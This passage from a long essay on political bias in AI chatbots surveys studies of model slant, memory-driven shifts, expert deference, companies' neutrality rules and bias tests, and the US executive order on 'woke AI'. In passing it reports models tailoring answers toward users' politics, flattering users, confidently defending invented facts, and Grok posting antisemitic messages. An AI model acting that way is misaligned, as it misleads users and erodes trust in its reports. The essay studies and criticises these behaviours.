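| Google | 7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Only the Post's column is about left and right. Bruinsma and colleagues classified each text as for or against a proposal, and the proposals came from across Swedish politics. Grok usually wrote one-sided text in favour of both left-wing and right-wing proposals, though it supported strict migration and crime policies more than the other models did.

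The researchers also measured each model's distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were nominally the closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure is also imprecise, because the parties' positions were always scored −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a perfectly neutral model would be between 1 and 2 points away from every party. The six models' distances were all between 1.45 and 1.92.

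*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, replicated the Post's test and offers the strongest clue to why the two tests disagree about OpenAI. With the Post's instructions, it found similar results for GPT-5.5. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the 30-word limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions, which had also required simple language and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided answers, though this effect was within the margin of error.

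The author then dropped questions where the position attributed to one side was unpopular even with that side's voters, such as the one about conquest. The share fell to 16%, and 81% of answers presented both sides. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same steps reduced the share from 38% to zero.

Changing the instructions and the questions was therefore enough to make GPT-5.5's answers mostly two-sided instead of mostly one-sided. The Swedish prompts were more like the replication's than the Post's, since they allowed much longer answers and asked for texts about a proposal. The two studies also differed in language, country and model version, and nobody has tested how much those differences matter. Another language model made the Swedish classifications, and people have not finished checking them.

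But a model can present both sides and still favour one. In the replication, two newer models rescored the final set of 95 answers from each model, looking for any preference. They found at least some preference for the left's arguments in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's. The scorers came from the same two companies as the models they were scoring, which is a weakness, although one scorer agreed with nearly all of the Post's original labels. The most plausible reading is that OpenAI's model usually gives both sides when it has room, but leans mildly left, and leaves out the other side when it has to be brief.

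Some of that lean could come from deference to experts. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects to treating scepticism about tariffs as left-wing, because ample evidence shows that tariffs do harm and most Republicans used to cite it. A model that never changed its answer on tariffs could have looked conservative before Donald Trump's presidency and liberal after it. Rent control would be a good test of this explanation. If models lean left because they follow experts, their answers on rent control should lean right.

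### Answers that depend on who is asking

These tests all used models with no information about the user. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bastiaan Bruinsma acknowledged that a regular user's history also becomes part of the context. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, draws on users' past conversations, even if they never asked it to remember anything.

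In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers to political questions. In the last days before the November midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates, voting advice, local news and the Trump administration, including how tariffs had affected the country. Two models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

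ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. They measured the average difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the average difference between two answers given under the same setting. The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

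The average effect is tiny and the results are preliminary, but individual answers could change a lot. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race, one answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the change came from what the answers emphasised.

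The text a model has just read can affect its answers more than what it remembers about the user. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models choose a side on 51 political questions before and after reading long texts by conservative or progressive figures. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27% and GPT-5's by 13.5%. GPT-5's positions shifted by only 1.7% when it looked up material for itself. Someone who uploads a think tank's report on housing before asking about rent control may get a different answer from someone who just asks.

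A model's tendencies can be stable on average while its answers vary with the length limit, the wording, the documents in the conversation and, to a small extent, the user's politics. It is therefore misleading to treat a model's position as a single fixed opinion. On present evidence, the form of the question matters far more than the user's party.

To test models on tariffs and rent control, researchers would need to ask each question many times, in different forms, through the accounts of both Democrats and Republicans. If a model rejected rent control when Republicans asked and accepted it when Democrats asked, it would be matching its answers to its users' politics, and its average answer would hide that.

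## The case for following the experts

Someone who asks a chatbot whether Buy American rules create factory jobs rarely has the time or training to check the research. They can rely on what most economists think, what most other people think, or a hunch. Supporters of deferring to experts say that relying on economists is most likely to lead to a true belief, and that a model that gives all three equal weight leaves its user worse informed.

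### Judging experts without being one

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that this sort of trust has to be blind, because a layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson without those reasons can still have good grounds for thinking the expert has some. For example, a patient who knows no pharmacology can know that the doctor is qualified and that earlier patients recovered.

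Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials each holds, what interests might distort their judgement, and how often they have been right before. To show how much interests can matter, he cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

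Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Economists are at a disadvantage here because many of their claims can never be checked this way. For example, nobody can observe how many jobs the United States would have had without NAFTA. Economists look better on credentials and open argument, since the panel's professors publish work that rivals try to refute.

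The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about lay judgement. Using global warming as her example, she argued in 2011 that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can tell whether scientists deserve trust, without assessing the science. They can check whether the scientists have relevant expertise, avoid cherry-picking data or misrepresenting opponents, and answer criticism from their peers, and then whether those who pass these tests agree. Critics reply that people who start with a mistaken opinion need these criteria most and are the least likely to apply them well. A language model could run the checks for them, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the model.

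Goldman also distinguishes real experts, who must hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, from people who only have a reputation for expertise. A critic can therefore accept Goldman's whole account and still deny that economists are experts on trade. The economist Bryan Caplan has tried hardest to answer this objection.

### Caplan's case against the public

Caplan set out his argument in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay that previewed his book of the same name. His evidence is the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, which in 1996 put identical questions to 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans. Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, reports statistically significant differences on 34 of the 37 questions. He sorts the disagreements into four biases:

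- Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to see exploitation in dealings with foreigners where economists see mutual gain. "Too many immigrants" was a major reason for the economy not doing better according to 47% of the public, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all.
- Make-work bias treats jobs as the goal, instead of what workers produce. Economists generally thought downsizing was good for the economy and the public did not, even when the question was about effects twenty years ahead.
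- Anti-market bias is a reluctance to explain prices by supply and demand. That was how 89% of economists, but only 26% of the public, explained the 1996 jump in oil prices.
- Pessimistic bias is the belief that things are getting worse. The public thought living standards had fallen over the previous two decades, and economists thought they had risen.

Caplan argued against the theory that a well-informed minority decides elections because other voters' errors cancel out. If 10% of voters are well informed and the other 90% vote at random, the random votes split evenly and the informed 10% decide the result. The theory fails if most uninformed voters err in the same direction, because their errors then add up.

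He presumes that when experts and laypeople disagree, the experts are probably right. He accepts that bias could defeat this presumption, so he tests the biases that critics of economists usually name. Some critics say economists are biased because they are rich and have secure jobs. Adjusting for income, income growth, job security, gender and race shrank the gap between economists and the public only slightly, and well-paid non-economists with secure jobs answered much like everyone else. Other critics say economists are right-wing, but the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat, and adjusting for party and ideology made the gap slightly larger. Education did matter, since the gap between economists and the best-educated non-economists was 77% as large as the gap between economists and people with average schooling.

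### From a gap to an error

None of this shows directly that the public is wrong. The adjustments compare economists with non-economists who have the same income and politics, so the remaining difference is the effect of being an economist. That effect includes knowing the evidence, but it would also include any mistakes economists pick up in graduate school and any outlook that attracts people to the subject. A survey like this can't separate these influences, because almost everyone with the training is an economist.

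The education result has the same problem, because schooling might bring people closer to the truth about the economy or just closer to the opinions of other educated people. Caplan concedes that economists could be wrong "for a presently unknown reason", but says that the burden of proof now lies with their critics. The abstract of *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) rejects self-interest only as the *sole* explanation for the gap, so it could still be part of the explanation.

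So the argument depends mostly on the presumption in favour of experts, which is stronger on some questions than on others. It's barely needed when a fact settles the question. In one survey that Caplan cites, 41% of Americans put foreign aid among the two largest items in the federal budget and only 14% put Social Security there, and anyone can look up the budget. Political scientists have also compared demographically similar people who do well and badly on tests of political knowledge. That method doesn't assume economists are right, and Caplan says the findings are compatible with his. The presumption is weaker when the question is whether something is a "major reason" the economy isn't doing better, because "major" is as ambiguous as "significant" was in the Buy American statement.

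The public also partly agrees with economists. Econlib's *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias* compares the two groups' average ratings of 18 possible economic problems and finds a moderate positive correlation of 0.30. The correlation across all 37 questions is slightly negative, but that figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which direction each question's scale runs.

Deference, however, requires only that economists be right more often than the public on questions their research covers, not that the public be wrong in every disagreement. Caplan's evidence makes that likely but doesn't prove it. One can accept this evidence without accepting his remedies, which include relying less on democracy and perhaps giving graduates an extra vote. A model that tells a voter what economists have found leaves the decision to the voter, though some people object to expert authority even in this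 mild form.

Caplan thinks voters are irrational as well as uninformed, because a false belief about trade does almost no harm to the person who holds it and can feel good. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman disagreed in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argued that most people have never come across the arguments against their economic beliefs, so they can't take them into account. If he's right, AI models could do a lot of good by patiently explaining those arguments, since almost anyone can consult them.

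### Models as a channel for expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks language models are becoming that explainer. His essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on 3 March 2026, introduced the word "technocratising" to the debate, according to Language Log. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to everyone else, and that models are shifting some of it back. He builds on Matthews's essay *Pro-social media*, which offers "one cheer" for the models.

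Williams gives a commercial reason for models to follow experts. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes him as saying that companies hoping to profit from selling expert-level intelligence have little to gain from a partisan or misleading product, and that dangerous falsehoods expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. He also thinks models will persuade people better than human experts do. According to the news site Hvylya, his reasons are that a model can draw on enormous knowledge to answer one person's peculiar question, never tires of follow-ups, and doesn't make people feel looked down on.

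The commercial argument is weaker for economics than for many other subjects. Customers notice when a model's code fails to run, so a company whose model writes bad code loses business. But customers who get a wrong answer about tariffs will probably never find out, for the same reason that economists' track records are hard to check. Companies might then win business with models that give the answers customers like.

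Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, as Hvylya reports, says it comes mainly from his own heavy use of models. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information. He also grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", according to Hvylya, and that models could reduce the diversity of views. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* reports that he admits models invent facts and flatter users, but says they need only be better than social media.

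Others doubt the prediction. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, call the idea that chatbots push people towards expert consensus "seductive" and expect more polarisation. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, predicts that AI will weaken experts' authority. His opening example is the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment and answered criticism by pointing to his own status. Page and Williams could both be right, since a model that passes on what most specialists think also helps people see when one confident professor disagrees with the majority.

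Williams's essay is mainly a forecast that AI models will spread expert opinion. Whether they should do so depends on how much that opinion is worth.

### When experts copy each other

Forty economists who agree may not amount to forty separate pieces of evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing from the followers adds nothing to hearing from the guru, and he shows why with Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. When one expert accepts a claim, the odds that it is true go up by this ratio:

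P(first expert accepts it, if true) ÷ P(first expert accepts it, if false)

When a second expert agrees, they go up again by:

P(second agrees with first, if true) ÷ P(second agrees with first, if false)

Suppose an expert accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a listener starts out giving a claim a 50% chance of being true. If the expert accepts the claim, that probability rises to 70%. If a second, equally accurate expert judges independently and also accepts it, the probability rises to about 84%. But if the second expert always copies the first, their agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the probability stays at 70%. It also stays at 70% if the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

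The philosopher David Coady disputes this in *When experts disagree*, saying that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it isn't true in general. The principle might fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Such followers do add some information, because a worse guru would have attracted fewer of them.

Economists are not fully independent of one another. They learn from similar textbooks, and the panel draws on a handful of elite departments. Špecián (2024) notes in *Machine Advisors* that experts' peers put pressure on them to conform. But Goldman's standard requires less than full independence. An economist who hears a colleague's argument, looks for flaws in it and then agrees adds some support for it, because the search might have exposed a bad argument. Academic careers reward people for finding such flaws. Gordon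 and Dahl also found no tendency for members of the same department to vote together, so the panel's votes don't look like those of a few gurus and their followers. A mistake common to the whole profession would be much harder to detect, and Goldman offers laypeople no good way to spot one.

The objection applies more strongly to AI models. A model that has learned the consensus from economists' writing is much like the guru's follower, so neither its agreement nor a second model's is further evidence that the economists are right. If economists come to rely on models when forming their own views, the loss of diversity that Williams worries about would make future agreement among economists weaker evidence too.

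### When the consensus isn't there

A model can also be wrong about what experts think. Roper makes this complaint, and the models' weaker results on questions that divide the panel give it some support. The models that Špecián discussed in 2024 presented made-up claims as confidently as facts, and sometimes defended them when users objected. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still easily mistake a claim that appears often in print for one that most specialists accept.

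When a model cites a consensus among economists, it should explain where that consensus comes from, because otherwise the user is deferring to the model. For a panel vote, a model with web access can report the exact statement, the number who agreed and the date, all of which the user can check. On the many questions that no panel has voted on, the model should say that it is inferring the balance of opinion from the literature.

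### How much agreement is enough?

Goldman thinks laypeople can side with the majority when all or nearly all experts agree, provided that each expert is at least slightly reliable and partly independent of the others. He thinks this is unwarranted when the split is closer, because the smaller group can be more reliable. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he says, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists.

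A calculation with 40 economists shows how the weight of a majority changes. Each economist takes a side, and each accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The listener again starts at 50–50. Each economist who agrees with a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, and each who disagrees divides them by 1.5. In the third column, every ten economists count as one to allow for copying, so a majority of 36 counts as 3.6.

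| Economists who agree | Chance the claim is true, if all judge independently | Chance the claim is true, if ten count as one | What a deferring model would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (38 of 40) | over 99.99% | 81% | State the conclusion, with the reason for it |
| 70% (28 of 40) | 99.8% | 66% | Say what most think, and why the others disagree |
| 45% (18 of 40) | 16% | 46% | Report the split and take no side |

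The numbers are illustrative, but the second column can't be right for real panels, since few people would treat a 28 to 12 vote as near-certain proof. Once the calculation allows for copying, 70% agreement supports a mild leaning and 45% supports almost nothing. At 70%, a model should also check who is in the minority, because if the 12 dissenters include most of the specialists in the subject, their view may deserve more weight than the majority's.

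A single percentage can also leave out the experts who take no side. On the school vouchers question in the 2013 comparison, about half the panel agreed that vouchers would help, and more than two in five took no side. A model following the experts would report that most of those who took a side expected vouchers to help, and would also give the share who took none. It would be wrong to say that economists are evenly split or that they support vouchers.

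## The case for staying neutral

Economists' votes on school vouchers can help a parent predict what vouchers would do, but they don't settle whether she should support vouchers. Supporters of neutrality think a model should not take sides on disputed political questions like this one, even if it could make a good guess at the better answer.

### Why a model might hold back

A newspaper columnist who is wrong about tariffs misleads one paper's readers, and rival columnists respond, but a popular AI model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks. If ten million people asked a model about tariffs before an election, and its lean changed the votes of one in 500, 20,000 votes would move in the same direction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, uses similar reasoning about risky requests. It asks Claude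 to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

Voters can remove a government whose trade policy fails, but not an AI model. The economists on the panel are also unelected, but their votes are public, whereas a model's lean can come from many small training decisions that people outside the company never see. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals do when they deal with the public. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to the comparison, since a model has no licence to lose and nobody suffers the consequences of its mistakes. That criticism is aimed at the discretion Anthropic gives Claude, but it also supports neutrality, because if a doctor who could lose her licence avoids telling patients how to vote, there is more reason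 for a model that faces no such penalty to do the same.

Staying neutral may also help a model keep users' trust. Someone who decides that a chatbot favours the other party may stop believing it about vaccines or mortgages too. A model that argued for the economists' position would annoy many Republicans over tariffs and many on the left over rent control, and both groups could switch to a model that agreed with them. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that people will only use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas if they trust it to be objective. Perceived bias also makes a model less persuasive, and so less able to correct popular mistakes.

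The last argument is that people should reach political views by their own reasoning. Someone who accepts a model's view on rent control without learning the reasons can't defend it or notice when circumstances have changed. OpenAI similarly writes in its rulebook that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what society should choose (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

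These are good reasons for a model not to recommend a policy, but much weaker reasons for it to omit facts about the policy's effects, since people need those facts to reason from. A model that omits a well-supported finding also withholds it from millions of people at once.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI published the current version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can now take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so the older text is still a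 useful guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity.

In that older version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) separated factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give relevant context without taking a stance, except where fundamental human rights are at stake. "Should my city adopt rent control?" is partly factual and partly moral, and the two rules don't settle how to answer it.

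OpenAI's closest example is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer lists revenue and fairness as arguments for, lost investment and capital flight as arguments against, and ends with the point that the decision involves balancing economic effects and values. It is fair to both sides, but it doesn't estimate how much revenue a tax would raise or how much investment it would deter, so a reader wouldn't learn which claims are correct.

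OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards usually support the same view, but they conflict on Buy American rules, which most of the public, but few economists, credit with creating many factory jobs. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The popular belief deserves a large share of the answer if OpenAI means acceptance by the public, but much less if it means acceptance by specialists. In the rest of the passage, OpenAI asks for reliable sources, which favours the specialists, but the quoted sentence allows either reading.

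OpenAI wanted a plain answer without "false neutrality" when a question has "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Hardly any economic policy question is that easy, so a consensus among economists probably wouldn't be enough for this rule to apply.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic want Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A question can have one kind of consensus without the other. For example, researchers may broadly agree about what rent control does to the supply of rental homes, while people disagree about whether protecting current tenants justifies the policy's drawbacks. Claude can then report what researchers agree on, but should give several views on whether to adopt the policy. A balanced answer should still include awkward findings,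 because Askell and colleagues also require accuracy and comprehensiveness on politically sensitive topics.

Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify how much agreement makes a consensus, or among whom. The word "empirical" suggests a consensus of researchers rather than voters, but a 95% majority of researchers and a 70% majority could lead to different answers. The constitution is meant to guide judgement more than to supply rules, so Anthropic may have left this open deliberately.

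Google has come closest to making expert consensus the test for when a model should stay neutral. In an overview of Gemini, originally written for its predecessor, Bard, Google asks for a wide range of viewpoints when neither primary sources nor well-established expert consensus can verify an answer. By that standard, Gemini could state the economists' near-unanimous conclusion about NAFTA. Buy American rules would be harder, because many panel members took no side.

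xAI publishes many of the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, these told the model not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, which makes evidence the test and ignores popularity. xAI removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Instructions for Grok 4 that summer told it to look for sources representing all sides, and let it ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions. A rule like that could affect surveys of the kind that make a model choose between "agree" and "disagree".

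All these rules are defaults. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off balanced answers, for example to help students practise debating. OpenAI lets developers have its model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know the developer has done this. Users can also request one-sided text. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The model would break OpenAI's rules if it refused because the limit could stop cities accommodating growth.

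### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's political bias test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged from each side. In the neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative prompt, the user says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

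Another model then scores each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 (least biased) to 1, and even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above 0. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts led to more bias in the models' answers than charged conservative ones.

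The test doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the rules. If a model says that most economists oppose rent control, it is reporting other people's opinions, not its own. It also has to present the case for rent control only if the grader considers that viewpoint legitimate. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, so it could easily miss a bias it shared with them. The test also left out answers that used web search.

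OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that total includes recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

In a broader test covering the whole Model Spec, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to check 225 parts of the document. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. With fewer than three prompts per part on average, the results can't show much about political answers in particular, but they do show that models don't always follow published rules.

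In November 2025, Anthropic tested AI models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request made from opposing political positions, such as an essay for rent control and an essay against it. A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally detailed, well argued and willing to help. It separately scores whether the tested model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, Grok 4 on 96%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

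A model can pass this test and still take a side when a user makes it choose. Two models might write equally good essays for and against rent control. But when users ask whether a city should adopt it, one might always answer no, like most economists, and the other yes, like much of the public. Both would get the same score for even-handedness, because a reader can't tell from the essays which answer either model would give.

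Most AI models usually sided with the economists' panel when Gürdal and Torul made them choose, and GPT-5.5 leaned mildly left even when it gave both sides. OpenAI now lets its model take a side on request, so a good test of neutrality should include such requests and record which side the model takes.

The paired test could also penalise a model for being accurate. If the evidence against a policy is much stronger than the evidence for it, an honest essay against it will probably cite more and better studies. A grader looking for equal quality might count that as bias. The company could avoid this by scoring the tone and effort of the two essays separately from the strength of their evidence.

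### What the US government requires

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles that models must meet to be sold to federal agencies. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

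The order applies only to government purchases and warns against regulating models in the private market. But companies often sell similar models to agencies and the public, so the conditions could affect the models sold to both. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules has to pay for removing its model.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must obtain basic documents from vendors, including usage policies and descriptions of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more detail, such as a vendor's own bias tests. The guidance relies on these disclosures and doesn't set a passing score on any test.

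Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether a new tariff will raise prices for American shoppers. Most economists would expect it to, but the administration might prefer a different answer. This is a factual question, so the model should answer truthfully and say how uncertain the estimates are. Neutrality would apply if the employee asked whether the tariff was worth having, so the two principles, read literally, don't conflict here.

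The conflict is more likely to come from enforcement. An official who dislikes the answer could call it an ideological judgement, and the order gives no way to tell a finding from a judgement when one party rejects the finding. Its examples of bias are about race and sex, such as image generators that changed the race of historical figures, and none are about economics. A vendor worried about its contract might have its model answer that economists disagree about tariffs. That would look neutral, but it would break the truth-seeking principle if most economists agreed.

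### False balance

The most serious objection to neutrality is false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested its effects in 2016, using votes from the same panel of economists. Everyone in his experiment saw exactly how many economists had agreed and disagreed with each statement, but those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference than the others did between the issues on which economists nearly all agreed and those that divided them.

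Many chatbot answers give each side a paragraph and close with a line about values. Koehler's result suggests that stating the size of the majority among economists would help less than one might expect, because the two paragraphs would still make the sides seem evenly matched. A model could reduce the problem by giving the minority view less space or explaining why so few economists hold it.

Supporters of neutrality can reply that they never asked for equal space. OpenAI's rule calls for proportionate attention, and Anthropic's calls for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. That's a fair defence of the written rules, but it gives up one of neutrality's main attractions, that the model wouldn't have to judge who is right. A model has to judge how good the evidence for a view is to decide how much space the view deserves. The critics' worry about models with discretion and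 no accountability applies to that judgement too.

Overcorrecting for false balance could lead a model to present a 70% majority as unanimous. On a question like school vouchers, where much of the panel was undecided, a two-sided answer is accurate.

### Can a model be neutral at all?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, because bias gets in through the training data, the developers' choices and the way people use the system. They also see a philosophical problem, since what counts as neutral depends on where one starts.

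The philosopher Alan Montefiore gives the example of two children who ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, so his refusal helps that child. Likewise, a model that won't discuss Buy American rules leaves the popular belief about them unchallenged. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in its 2025 rulebook, where it called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

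Neutrality may still have value. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present a range of reasonable views, or take a position and disclose which way it leans. Developers can apply the same standards to every user and publish what they know about a model's biases.

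Some of these methods work better than others on questions where experts agree. Refusal is the easiest to apply consistently, but it withholds the most information. Presenting a range of views tells users more but risks false balance unless the answer also includes how much support each view has. Disclosure works only if the company knows which way its model leans, and published tests have produced conflicting results.

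Fisher and colleagues also suggest seeking neutrality across the market by having many models with different biases. Users could then compare answers, much as they might read several newspapers. This would currently work poorly for economic policy, because models from different companies mostly give the same answers.

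## The case for giving weight to the public

About three in four Americans think Buy American rules do a lot for factory jobs. Someone who wants a model to give weight to that belief could mean that its answers should reflect the range of opinion in the country, that a widely held belief is some evidence about what the rules do, or that the decision belongs to voters and a model should respect that. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different arguments and would require different behavior from a model.

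### Matching the spread of opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, worked out a way to measure whether a model reflects public opinion. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers could see how likely it was to pick each answer. They treated those probabilities as the model's spread of opinion and compared it with the spread among the people Pew surveyed. The score for one question is:

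1 − distance ÷ (number of answers − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in the survey chose "a great deal", a model that chose "a fair amount" would score better than one that chose "not at all". A score of 1 is a perfect match.

When a question has only two answers, the distance is the difference between two percentages, the same measure as the expert–public gap. On Buy American rules, where the gap was about 64 points, a model that endorsed the rules as rarely as the economists did would score 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. It would score 1 only if it endorsed them as often as the public did, so no model can get a perfect score on such a question and also match the economists.

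The models of the time reflected public opinion poorly. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer in their opinions to the population as a whole than any of the nine models was. Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative and moved them towards the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, so it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only a little. These models are long obsolete, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

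Taken literally, the standard is odd because a survey has thousands of respondents while a user gets one answer. A model with a perfect score would tell three in four users that Buy American rules create many jobs, and tell the rest that they don't. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to optimise for their measure, partly because a model that matched human opinion would also copy human prejudice. It makes more sense for a model to report the spread of opinion by mentioning that most Americans believe the rules work, which it can do whatever else it says about the rules.

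### Letting the public write the rules

Another way to represent the public is to ask people how a model should behave, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an early attempt. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed statements and added 1,127 of their own. The researchers found two opinion groups among the voters and kept the statements that had enough support in both. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with the ones Anthropic's staff had written.

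The researchers then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. Users found them equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias about traits such as disability. Both models' survey answers were closer to liberals' opinions than to conservatives' when scored by the method of Santurkar and colleagues. The model trained on the public's rules generally matched the population's answers less well than the model trained on Anthropic's.

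That result is less strange than it sounds. In the rules they added, the participants asked for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation" and opposed misinformation, but they never asked for a model that shared their opinions. Someone can believe that Buy American rules work and still want a chatbot to check whether they do.

The organisers had to make many choices. They invited only people who had talked and read about generative AI, because others had submitted confused statements in trials. They merged duplicates, so an idea that many people proposed counted once. They also dropped statements that divided the two opinion groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty first. A method that keeps only common ground offers little guidance on economic policy, where people often disagree about how to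 weigh the common good against individual rights and liberty.

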